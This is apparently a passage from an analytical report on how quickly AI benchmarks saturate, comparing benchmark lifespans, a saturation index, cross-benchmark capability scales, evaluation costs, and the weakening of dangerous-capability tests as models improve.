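These figures could be badly wrong, since the same curve predicted the scores so poorly. The estimate for the Remote Labor Index is the weakest because it starts from about ten successful projects, and better tools for video and 3D work could raise the score quickly without a new model. The order of saturation is more believable, since Brand and Burnham also thought that GDPval was closest to saturation and that the Remote Labor Index would probably last longest.

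At the faster rate, GDPval would have reached 90% around September 2026, and the Remote Labor Index would do so in late 2028. Tests built from paid work could therefore remain useful for two years or more after GDPval, the best-known early example, is saturated, even if agents improve at paid work as fast as they do at METR's software tasks.

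## Are benchmark lives getting shorter? The cases compared with sixty other benchmarks

Benchmarks from 2023 onwards have probably had shorter useful lives than those from around 2020, but the evidence is limited. Only three pairs of benchmarks in the five cases are similar enough to compare directly. Many of the newest benchmarks are still in use, so nobody knows yet how long they will last. Akhtar and colleagues covered sixty benchmarks, but they measured each one only once, so their results can't show whether useful lives have changed.

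### The five cases side by side

The table gives the months from release to each end point. "Open" means the benchmark hadn't reached the end point by the date of the latest scores.

| Regime | Benchmark | Released | First top score | (a) 90% of the ceiling | (b) Leaders tied | (c) Developers stop reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | ARC-AGI-1 | Nov 2019 | 0% | 73 | 80 | Open |
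| Leaderboard | MMLU | Sept 2020 | 48.9% | 30 | 46 | 55–71 |
| Leaderboard | GPQA Diamond | Nov 2023 | 39% | 20 | 25–27 | Open |
| Leaderboard | MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | 72.6% | 7–17 | 19 | Only some have stopped |
| Leaderboard | Humanity's Last Exam | Jan 2025 | 8.3% | 15 or open | 21, perhaps only stagnation | Open |
| Leaderboard | ARC-AGI-2 | Mar 2025 | Below 10% | 16 | 16 | Open |
| Agentic | SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | 33.2% | 20 | 22, Anthropic models only | 18 for OpenAI |
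| Agentic | METR tasks, version 1 | Mar 2025 | – | – | Imprecise after 9 | – |
| Agentic | SWE-bench Pro | Sept 2025 | 43.6% | 9 or open | 9, Anthropic models only | 10 for OpenAI |
| Agentic | Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 | Nov 2025 | Below 65% | Open after 10 | 10 | Open |
| Agentic | METR tasks, version 1.1 | Jan 2026 | – | – | Imprecise after 1–3 | – |
| Agentic | ARC-AGI-3 | Mar 2026 | 0.5% | 6 or open | 7 or open | Open |
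| Economic | GDPval | Sept 2025 | 47.6% | Open after 5 | Not established | Not established |
| Economic | Remote Labor Index | Oct 2025 | 2.5% | Open after 4 | Not established | Not established |

MMLU and GPQA Diamond are the fairest pair to compare. Both are four-option multiple-choice exams, and the best models started at fairly similar scores. The time to (a) fell by a third, from 30 months for MMLU to 20 for GPQA Diamond. The fall in (b) is harder to interpret, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions and GPQA Diamond has 198. A larger GPQA Diamond might have separated the leading models for longer.

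The first two versions of ARC-AGI share a designer and a format, and the time to (a) fell from 73 months for the first to 16 for the second. But for most of the first version's life, models could not yet reason at length. For the third pair, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, the time fell from 20 months to 9, but the 9-month figure holds only if Pro's ceiling is below 89%.

If benchmark lives weren't changing, each pair would be as likely to show a rise as a fall, and all three would show a fall one time in eight. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the same few models saturated several of these benchmarks, so the three pairs aren't independent.

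Comparisons across regimes mean much less. ARC-AGI-1 took 80 months to reach (b) and Terminal-Bench took 10, but they differ in tasks, scoring and starting scores as well as dates. The METR rows use a different end point, the date when the time horizons became too imprecise. Only MMLU has clearly reached (c), so that column can't show a trend.

### Unfinished lives and shared end dates

Leaving out the benchmarks that are still open would make lives seem to shorten even if nothing had changed. Suppose the benchmarks released each year have lives spread evenly between 6 and 42 months, averaging 24. Of those released a year ago, only the ones with lives under 12 months have ended, and they lasted 9 months on average. Someone who averaged only the completed lives would conclude that benchmarks now last less than half as long as before.

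One way around this is to count only benchmarks that are at least two years old and check whether each took at least two years to reach (a). ARC-AGI-1 and MMLU, from 2019 and 2020, both took longer than two years. GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench Verified, from 2023 and 2024, all took less. A split this clean would happen by chance one time in ten. None of the benchmarks from 2025 or 2026 is old enough to count, so the cases provide very little evidence about whether lives have kept shortening since 2024.

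The end dates also bunch together. Six of the table's nine dates for (a), counting the doubtful ones, fall between December 2025 and September 2026. If better models end the useful lives of older and newer tests at about the same time, the newest test will have the shortest life simply because it came out last. The table would look much the same whether progress had sped up steadily since 2020 or had come in one large burst in 2026.

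### Sixty benchmarks, measured once

A larger sample should help with some of these problems. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that had clear scoring and current leaderboards and that, generally, at least five reports had used. They then added others, such as tests in several languages, to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, size and answer format.

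The final sixty benchmarks range in age from 1 to 114 months. They include MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, so they overlap with the five cases.

For each benchmark, the researchers took the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅, and calculated

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the two models divided by its standard error. The index is 1 when the gap is zero and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of at least 0.7 high saturation and at least 0.9 very high.

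The number m is the effective sample size. An ordinary significance test would use n, the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of n. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest to look unsaturated merely because of their size.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and 14 of those were very highly saturated. The index doesn't depend on whether scores are near the ceiling, so it corresponds to end point (b) and also counts stagnation as saturation. LiveBench, which its makers regularly update, had an index of 0.99 although the best models scored only about 79%.

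### How the index depends on sample size

Take a benchmark with 500 questions on which the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best scores 76%.

| Effective sample size | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 (square root of 500) | 12.4 points | 0.32 | 0.90 | Very high |
| 500 (all questions) | 2.6 points | 1.53 | 0.10 | Low |

The same scores can make a benchmark count as saturated or not, depending on the effective sample size used. When Akhtar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the full number of questions, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed at the same level on their five-level scale. A larger effective sample can only lower the index, so every benchmark that changed level moved down. The count of 29 would therefore be smaller with the full number of questions, and larger with an effective sample size of 1 for every benchmark.

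The full n isn't clearly the better choice, at least with the same cut-offs. Five equally good models would get different scores by chance, and if their errors were independent, the best would typically lead the fifth by about 1.6 standard errors, which gives an index of only 0.07. On MATH-500, for example, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, too close for an ordinary significance test to separate. The benchmark's index is 0.92 by the default method but about 0.14 with the full n, which would count as low saturation.

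The default setting errs in the other direction on benchmarks with more than about 120 questions. It can label one highly saturated even though an ordinary statistical test would find a real difference between first and fifth place. So the finding that "nearly half of benchmarks are saturated" partly depends on the chosen setting.

The order of the benchmarks is more stable. The rank correlation between the two versions of the index is 0.92, so comparisons between groups of benchmarks are easier to trust than the total. These comparisons still depend on accurate records. The paper's example entry for GPQA Diamond lists 564 questions instead of 198, although the mistake hardly matters because correcting it only raises the index from about 0.80 to 0.88.

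### What predicts a high index

When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together, age and test size had the most consistent links with saturation. Their statistical model explained 88% of the variation in the index, but it used at least nine kinds of predictor and was fitted to only sixty benchmarks, so it may fit new benchmarks much less well.

The link with test size is partly built into the formula. If the invented benchmark had 8,000 questions instead of 500 and the scores stayed the same, its index would fall from 0.90 to 0.66. Larger tests measure small differences more precisely, but the link doesn't show that models take longer to master larger tests.

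Most of the other properties made no clear difference once the researchers took age into account.

| Property | Benchmarks in each group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public or private test questions | 56 public, 4 private | No clear difference |
| Answer format | 28 closed, 31 open-ended | No clear difference |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only more saturated, but 16 months older on average |
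| Questions built from templates | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference |
| Known quality problems | 40 with, 20 without | Those with problems more saturated, but 21 months older on average |

The result on private questions is weak because the sample contains only four private benchmarks. If half of public benchmarks saturated and private ones were half as likely to, two or more of the four private ones would still saturate about a quarter of the time, and private benchmarks would then seem to last no longer than public ones. Akhtar and colleagues say they reject the idea that private tests last longer, but it would be safer to say they couldn't tell.

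Benchmarks written by experts seemed to resist saturation better than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, as old benchmarks that remained unsaturated. The scores they used seem to date from about autumn 2025. By July 2026 the leading models were tied on each of the first two versions of ARC-AGI, so at least one of these examples was soon out of date.

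### Why one snapshot can't show a change

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for the oldest. This trend was not statistically significant. If the youngest and oldest groups had about 20 benchmarks each, the difference between 42.9% and 54.5% would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

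Even a clear trend wouldn't show whether benchmark lives are getting shorter. If 43% of benchmarks had always saturated within two years, and most of the rest were hard enough to last a long time, a snapshot would find about 43% of young benchmarks saturated and a slightly higher share of old ones, although lives hadn't changed. The snapshot would look the same if 55% of the old benchmarks had saturated over five years and 43% of the new ones had saturated in under two, but in that case lives would have shortened a great deal.

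To tell these two histories apart, researchers would need to know how many of the old benchmarks were saturated when they were under two years old, but Akhtar and colleagues recorded each benchmark's current top five scores, not its past ones. They recommend that future studies follow leaderboards over time.

Their selection rules make the problem worse. A benchmark that saturated so quickly that developers soon dropped it could easily miss the requirement of five reports, so this rule removes short lives, especially among newer benchmarks. An old benchmark that nobody tests new models on would fail the requirement of a current leaderboard. That rule probably removes many old benchmarks that had saturated, which makes old benchmarks look more durable than they were.

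In a slide deck, the EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind the study, says that "cumulative exposure, not visibility, drives convergence." But in the paper, the group says that the analysis doesn't identify the cause. Older benchmarks have had more exposure, but they have also faced more years of general progress, and a snapshot can't separate the two.

### Earlier evidence

The idea that benchmarks saturate ever faster owes a lot to one chart. Kiela and colleagues first drew it in 2021 and updated it in 2023 in Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*. Many people know it from Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, which uses data from 1998 to 2023. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a METR researcher, reproduces the chart as evidence that the pace keeps increasing.

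The chart sets the best score in each benchmark's original paper to −1 and human performance to 0, and the lines for newer benchmarks mostly rise to 0 more steeply. But reaching human level isn't the same as saturation, and the slope depends heavily on a benchmark's starting score. If humans score 90%, a benchmark that starts at 85% needs to gain 5 points to reach 0, while one that starts at 40% needs to gain 50.

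Even by the chart's own measure, the trend wasn't steady. Models reached human level within a year on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, and even faster on its successor, SuperGLUE. Contextual AI notes that researchers responded with much harder tests, and that the curves then became slightly less steep. Models took more than three years to reach the estimated expert score of 90% on MMLU, one of those harder tests. A comparison running from GLUE to MMLU would show benchmark lives getting longer.

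Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) conducted a much larger survey in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. They used Papers With Code, a public database of results, to study 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. They sorted 1,079 curves of record scores by shape: 460 rose fairly steadily, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat before jumping suddenly. They concluded that many benchmarks quickly approached saturation or stagnation, especially in recent years.

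This history doesn't measure how long benchmarks stayed useful. Ott and colleagues scaled each curve to its own range of scores, so a flat curve may have been near the ceiling or far below it. They estimated that the database contained only about a third of record results, and missing records can make a curve look flat. Almost half of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates. Many of those probably fell out of use because few people were interested in them, not because models had mastered them.

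Krakauer fitted growth curves to single benchmarks and chose between curve shapes with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The S-curve beat the straight line by 25.9 to 27.0 points on MMLU and by 16.7 to 29.6 on GPQA Diamond. But these S-curves have four parameters and were fitted to only seven record scores for MMLU and eight for GPQA Diamond. With the usual correction for small samples, the straight line would beat the S-curve on both benchmarks.

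The slopes also don't show whether newer tests saturate faster. Across all the models in Krakauer's data, scores rose by about 9 points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The same research group released both tests about six months apart, so slopes can differ about fourfold between tests of nearly the same age.

### Other reasons for shorter lives

Measures that don't depend on the life of any one benchmark also suggest that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in its capabilities index, which combines many tests, became 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons became 40% faster that October. If nothing else changed, models would cross the same range of difficulty in 47% less time by the first figure and 29% less by the second. The one-third fall in benchmark life between MMLU and GPQA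 Diamond is within that range, but the 78% fall between the first two versions of ARC-AGI is well above it.

A benchmark's life depends partly on how difficult its designers make it. The next table uses the success curve from METR's tasks to estimate how many times the time horizon must double for the top score to rise from its first value to 90% of the ceiling. Dividing the benchmark's life by that number roughly removes the effect of the starting score.

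| Benchmark | Months to (a) | Doublings needed | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 30 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 20 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7–17 | 1.5–2.0 | 5–8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro, if its ceiling is 89% | 9 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

MMLU-Pro's short life is largely due to its high starting score. The other differences remain after the adjustment, so high starting scores don't explain them. The calculation assumes that exam questions and programming tasks follow the same success curve. This is doubtful because that curve predicted scores on the economic benchmarks badly.

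Making a benchmark very hard at first can also lengthen its measured life without making it more informative. El Filali and Bedar report a suggestion from Ofir Press of SWE-bench that builders aim for "-200%", meaning questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero. Such a benchmark would be no use for comparing models in its first months or years, as happened with ARC-AGI-1, but that time would still count towards its life.

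Competition between developers may push benchmark builders the other way. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests that when existing tests can't separate similar models, people look for tests that can. New benchmarks may therefore contain too many tasks close to what the current leading models can do. Such a benchmark separates today's models well, but the next models may solve most of it at once. The post also warns that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might provide only three independent pieces of evidence, because benchmarks have much in common.

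More effort now goes into the best-known tests, as the growth of the ARC-AGI contests shows. If this effort were the main cause of saturation, we would expect popular benchmarks to saturate more. Akhtar and colleagues found only a weak correlation between saturation and citations after adjusting for age (0.22), and almost none between saturation and how often developers used a benchmark in their reports (0.05). Neither was significant, but with sixty benchmarks a correlation has to be about 0.25 to reach significance, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Citations are also a poor measure of how much a company trains its models for a test.

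Contamination could shorten benchmarks' lives if developers now collect more of the web, including published questions and solutions. It probably raised scores on SWE-bench Verified. But the leading models can also tie on benchmarks designed to limit it. LiveCodeBench, which adds new programming problems over time, had a saturation index of 0.77, and LiveBench's was higher. Nobody has shown that contamination shortens benchmarks' lives by more months now than it did in 2020.

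People also remember best the benchmarks that saturated quickly. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) says that tests meant to stay hard for years saturate in months, and mentions a 30-point gain in one year on Humanity's Last Exam. Yet 13 months after that exam's release, the record score was still below 50%, and GPQA Diamond took about two years to saturate.

MirrorCode, in which models rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, shows how uncertain a new benchmark's life can be. Tom Adamczewski said on Epoch AI's podcast that it was meant to be very hard, but models had mastered many of its early tasks before release. Epoch AI and METR launched it in June 2026, and two weeks later the best score was 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). On METR's success curve, reaching 90% from there would take a little over three doublings, or about a year at the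 current rate. MirrorCode's builders could extend its life by adding harder tasks based on much larger programs, which run to tens of millions of lines of code at the largest.

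## How models are compared after a benchmark saturates

Once the leading models are tied on a benchmark, the cheapest way to keep comparing them is to combine its scores with scores from other tests. Researchers can also build harder tests, or measure something other than accuracy. Combined scores still depend on a few hard tests at the top of the scale, which are getting expensive to build and run. Tests that developers relied on to rule out a dangerous ability are probably the hardest to replace.

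### Joining benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index can compare two models that have never taken the same test. To build it, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b is the benchmark's slope and σ is the logistic function. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, its slope is steep, and scores rise quickly as capability passes that difficulty.

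In the invented example below, the old benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Models Q and R have scores on both benchmarks, P only on the old one, and S only on the new one.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | – | 0 |
| Q | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| R | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| S | – | 73% | 4 |

On the old benchmark, the logarithm of the odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), directly gives capabilities of 0, 1 and 2 for P, Q and R. On the new benchmark, the same calculation gives −2 for Q and −1 for R. Q and R are one unit apart on both tests, so the new benchmark's slope is also 1. Q's capability of 1 is two units below the new benchmark's difficulty, so that difficulty is 3. S scores 73% on the new benchmark, which puts it one unit above that difficulty, at a capability of 4. On the old benchmark, S would score about 98%, only 10 points more than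 R, although S is as far above R in capability as R is above P.

The method fails if too few models have taken both tests. If only Q had taken both, its 12% score would fit a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 3, a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2, or a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 5. S's capability would then be 4, 2.5 or 7, respectively, and the data wouldn't be enough to determine which is correct.

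Even two shared models may not be enough if both do badly on the new test. Suppose the test has 100 questions, and Q gets two right and R gets three. The estimated slope is then shallow and the estimated difficulty very high, which puts S at about 13. If R had got five right, S would be at about 6.

Ho and colleagues left out every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. That left 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had scored well on them. According to Epoch AI, the current index uses 41 benchmarks and a Bayesian version of the method that also estimates uncertainty.

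The index has no maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but the units are arbitrary and the spacing between scores depends on the assumed curve. Still, in the original paper, estimated capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which are not part of the index, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone.

A single overall score also doesn't show what a model is good at. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, than their overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, a test with images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models did better than predicted. Someone choosing a model for programming would learn more from a good programming test than from an overall score.

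The index also can't recover information that the benchmarks don't contain. If ten of its tests are saturated, they provide almost no information about which leading model is better, and the comparison depends on the few that aren't. Errors in answer keys make this worse, because the formula assumes that scores can reach 100%. If such errors cap scores at 94% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, a perfect model would appear to be only 2.75 units above the benchmark's difficulty.

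### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR estimated how much faster Anthropic is now improving its models, mainly using AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and saw data on unreleased models. The table compares AECI growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025, using figures from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

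| Estimate | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times | 1.5–2.8 (95% interval) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | – | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times | – |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | 1.3–3 |

The last range is METR's judgement of what wouldn't surprise it, although Mowshowitz (2026) calls it a confidence interval in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

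Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and roughly what they covered.

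Mowshowitz notes that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace, could explain the released models alone, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted quite well.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's progress sped up for the same reason as OpenAI's, only later. OpenAI's pace of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If both companies got a one-time boost from the same technique, Anthropic's speedup is weak evidence that AI is now accelerating AI research. Epoch AI likewise found that a separate, faster trend for reasoning models best fitted three of its four measures of progress.

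METR's time horizons don't clearly show the speed-up either. If the index rises linearly with the logarithm of the horizon, a 1.9-fold increase in the index's growth rate should nearly halve the horizon's doubling time. But METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, is no shorter than its earlier estimate for models since 2024. The two estimates are based on different tasks, and the horizons cover all developers, for which the index shows a smaller speed-up. Still, a factor of two is only a plausible estimate of how much faster benchmarks will saturate, and it applies to one company.

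### Building tests that last longer

Epoch AI pointed out in May 2026 that the older reasoning benchmarks used only text, were easy to grade, and consisted of tasks that experts could do within hours and did better than models. It suggests making harder benchmarks by giving up at least one of these features.

| Feature given up | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Finding the step in an IKEA manual that first uses each labelled part | Models are improving quickly at visual tasks |
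| Short tasks | Writing a C compiler as good as the ones people use | Each attempt is slow and expensive |
| Easy grading | Judges marking AI solutions at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | Experts have to grade every answer |
| Human superiority | Solving open problems in mathematics | Nobody knows how hard the problems are |

The IKEA test shows that a hard benchmark can still be made with few resources. Epoch AI's staff made it at an offsite meeting with one piece of furniture, and the top models scored around 40%. The staff's rough trials suggested that people could complete it in well under half an hour.

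Making a benchmark's tasks longer doesn't guarantee that it will stay useful for longer. On GraphWalks, which requires a model to keep track of a great deal of text, Claude Mythos scored 80%, though no earlier model had reached 40%. Models also did well on MirrorCode, where they could rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski guessed would take an engineer several weeks without AI. Adamczewski thinks precise instructions help because a model can check its own progress and keep going for far longer than its working memory would allow.

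Benchmarks would perhaps gain the most by giving up easy grading, since most real work has no answer key. Epoch AI suggests using contests and reviews in which people already judge each other's work. An AI could submit a paper to a conference, an article to a law review or a story to a writing competition. This would apply the field's own standards, but the judges would change from year to year, and a few submissions per model can't distinguish models of similar ability.

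FrontierMath: Open Problems uses problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but solutions are still easy to grade. Mathematicians contribute each problem together with a program that checks proposed solutions. A suitable problem might ask for an object with certain properties, because a program can test the properties even if nobody knows how to find the object. No solution has been published when a problem enters the set, so a model can't have memorised one.

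Results on benchmarks made of problems people haven't solved are harder to use for comparing models. If two models solve nothing, the benchmark can't separate them, and if one model solves a single problem, that may reflect luck or a method that happened to suit it. Epoch AI therefore treats each problem as a case study and doesn't expect a simple percentage to be very informative. In May 2026 it considered tests beyond human ability far from saturated. But later that year AI solved a number of well-known open problems in mathematics, so people's failure to solve a problem is no longer a strong reason to expect it to stay unsolved.

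Optimisation problems grade how good a solution is instead of marking it pass or fail. AlgoTune measures how much faster a model can make numerical programs, so a model that triples a program's speed beats one that doubles it. PostTrainBench measures how well an agent can improve another language model through further training. The best human result is a useful reference point on such tests, but models can exceed it. There is still a limit to how fast a program can run. As models approach the best possible solution, their scores will bunch together, and people may not realise that the limit is near.

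Builders can also replace tasks regularly, as the Terminal-Bench team has done. Burnham recommends starting with a few tasks near the hard end of the planned range. If models solve them, the builders have lost only weeks and can change direction. Starting small would help most with long construction times, since builders could still adjust the difficulty late in the project.

Keeping the replacement tasks private should limit contamination, but it may not make scores more useful to customers. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of AI developers, customers, funders and regulators. When benchmark tasks and weightings were hidden, the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks but grew on a few. The simulation used invented preferences and simple rules, and they present it as a source of hypotheses, so the result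 is only a reason to check how hiding tasks affects real benchmarks.

### Measuring price and prediction error

Evaluators can still use a saturated benchmark to track the lowest price at which any model reaches a fixed score, such as 75%. That price can keep falling long after the leading models have tied. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the price of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year, halving roughly every three months.

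How fast the price of reaching a given score falls depends heavily on the test and the score. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year.

A company that needs to answer millions of fairly easy questions may care more about price than about which model is best. But price can't show which of two expensive models would do better on a harder problem. A developer can also lower its prices without improving its models, or train a small model to do well on one popular test.

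Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each point, the model gives a probability p to the piece of text that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p. A loss of 1.10 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among three equally likely options, and a loss of 0.69 corresponds to two options. Unlike a test score, the loss changes a little with almost any improvement in prediction, so it can separate models that would get the same questions right.

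OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured on its own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

This is strong evidence that something changed in how OpenAI trains its base models, but it doesn't show that their abilities are growing seven times faster. Nobody knows how much a given fall in loss adds to the length of task a model can complete. The measure leaves out the later training that teaches models to reason and use tools. Other developers can't run the same test because the code is private, and losses on different texts aren't comparable. Loss also has a lower limit, because no model can perfectly predict what a person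 will write next.

### What evaluation costs

Harder tests cost more to run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents under standard conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 task attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 per attempt. But Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running a leading model once through GAIA, a test of general assistance, can cost $2,829. Evaluating one agent on PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500.

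These prices are mostly for one attempt at each task, and agents are inconsistent. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, one agent succeeded on 60% of tasks in a single run, but on only 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. Repeating the leaderboard's whole evaluation eight times would cost around $320,000. The project has paused testing new models to work on reliability.

Spending more doesn't always improve the result. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold scored 40% for $1,577, and another scored 42% for $171. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy would make the two look almost identical.

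Timing people on long tasks costs even more. A suite of 31 week-long tasks would need nearly 5,000 hours of human work, which would cost about half a million dollars at an assumed $100 an hour. That is more than twelve times what the leaderboard spent.

Expert judgement may be the scarcest input to a good benchmark, as Esposito and Zhang argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. In their data on more than a thousand professionals from the labour platform micro1, work pays more when it needs more judgement and is harder to reduce to rules. The higher pay is consistent with a shortage of such people, but it doesn't show how fast the cost of a good benchmark rises as models improve.

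Esposito and Zhang's argument about who pays is stronger. A good benchmark helps customers, researchers and governments, most of whom pay nothing for it. A builder who receives only a fifth of the total benefit will stop investing when another dollar would still produce five dollars of benefit overall. They therefore argue for public funding of benchmarks, with secret tasks but published procedures.

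When a test is made of short questions, researchers can greatly reduce the work of running it by using fewer of them. One method estimates a model's MMLU score from 100 questions instead of 14,000, with an error of about 2%. That error is small enough for a rough ranking but larger than the gaps between the top models on a saturated test.

Savings on agent benchmarks are smaller. Ndzomga proposes using only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because results that are hard to predict are the most informative. In the usual statistical model, the information from one task is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so a task with a 50% chance gives about as much information as five tasks with a 95% chance. The filter removed 44 to 70% of tasks and mostly preserved the agents' ranking, though not their exact scores. Running one agent on the leaderboard's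 benchmarks typically costs about $800, so the filter would save roughly $350 to $560 if all tasks cost the same.

The filter needs enough tasks of medium difficulty, and SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, had only four. Saturation causes a similar problem, because a task that half of all past agents solved may be easy for all the current top agents. Picking tasks by the results of recent strong agents would help for a while, but a saturated benchmark would have hardly any tasks of medium difficulty left for them. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark again after a major jump in ability.

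### Epoch AI's case for optimism

Burnham calls this a golden age of benchmarking. Earlier models could do so little that there wasn't much to measure, and now a good test can reveal far more. Burnham's rule is that if you want an AI to do a task today and can't get it to succeed after half a day of trying, you have the start of a benchmark.

Adamczewski argues on Epoch AI's podcast that new benchmarks can cost millions of dollars, but what AI can do also matters more. If every other benchmark were saturated, the one team with a working test would have something very valuable. Burnham suggests comparing the cost of benchmarks with AI companies' revenue. Relative to that revenue, the cost may not be growing much.

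AI can also help people build benchmarks faster. Adamczewski guessed, with little confidence, that AI had doubled the speed of work on MirrorCode, and thought three engineers could have finished it much sooner than one. In the earlier example with a doubling time of 3.6 months, cutting construction from 12 months to 6 would raise a benchmark's useful life from 14.5 months to 20.5. Some work is harder to speed up, though. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, the slow part is thinking of suitable problems, and Burnham doesn't find AI very good at that.

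Epoch AI builds benchmarks, so its staff have a reason to be hopeful about them, but I find no obvious error in their argument that new tests remain possible. The argument is weaker on who will fund those tests, since builders don't automatically get paid for a benchmark's value. It also depends on people being able to wait for the next test, which is harder to accept when the old one was a safety check.

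### When a safety test saturates

Developers use some benchmarks to show that a model can't do something dangerous. For example, if a model fails most tasks that AI research requires, it probably can't automate that research. Once a model passes these tasks, the developer can no longer make this argument. That doesn't show the model is dangerous, because the tasks may be much easier than the real work, but the developer then needs harder tests or a different kind of evidence.

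Anthropic has relied partly on its employees' opinions to assess its models. wunan quotes a discussion of one of the company's system cards, the reports that accompany new models, which described all its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation. Heavy users at the company reported a median twofold gain in productivity. The commenter suspected this was too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

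METR (2026) raised similar doubts in May, when it reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion.

By September 2026, Anthropic was also using the trend in overall capability. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz. This kind of evidence doesn't depend on a model failing any particular task, but it is indirect, because it shows how fast models are improving and the share due to AI still has to be worked out.

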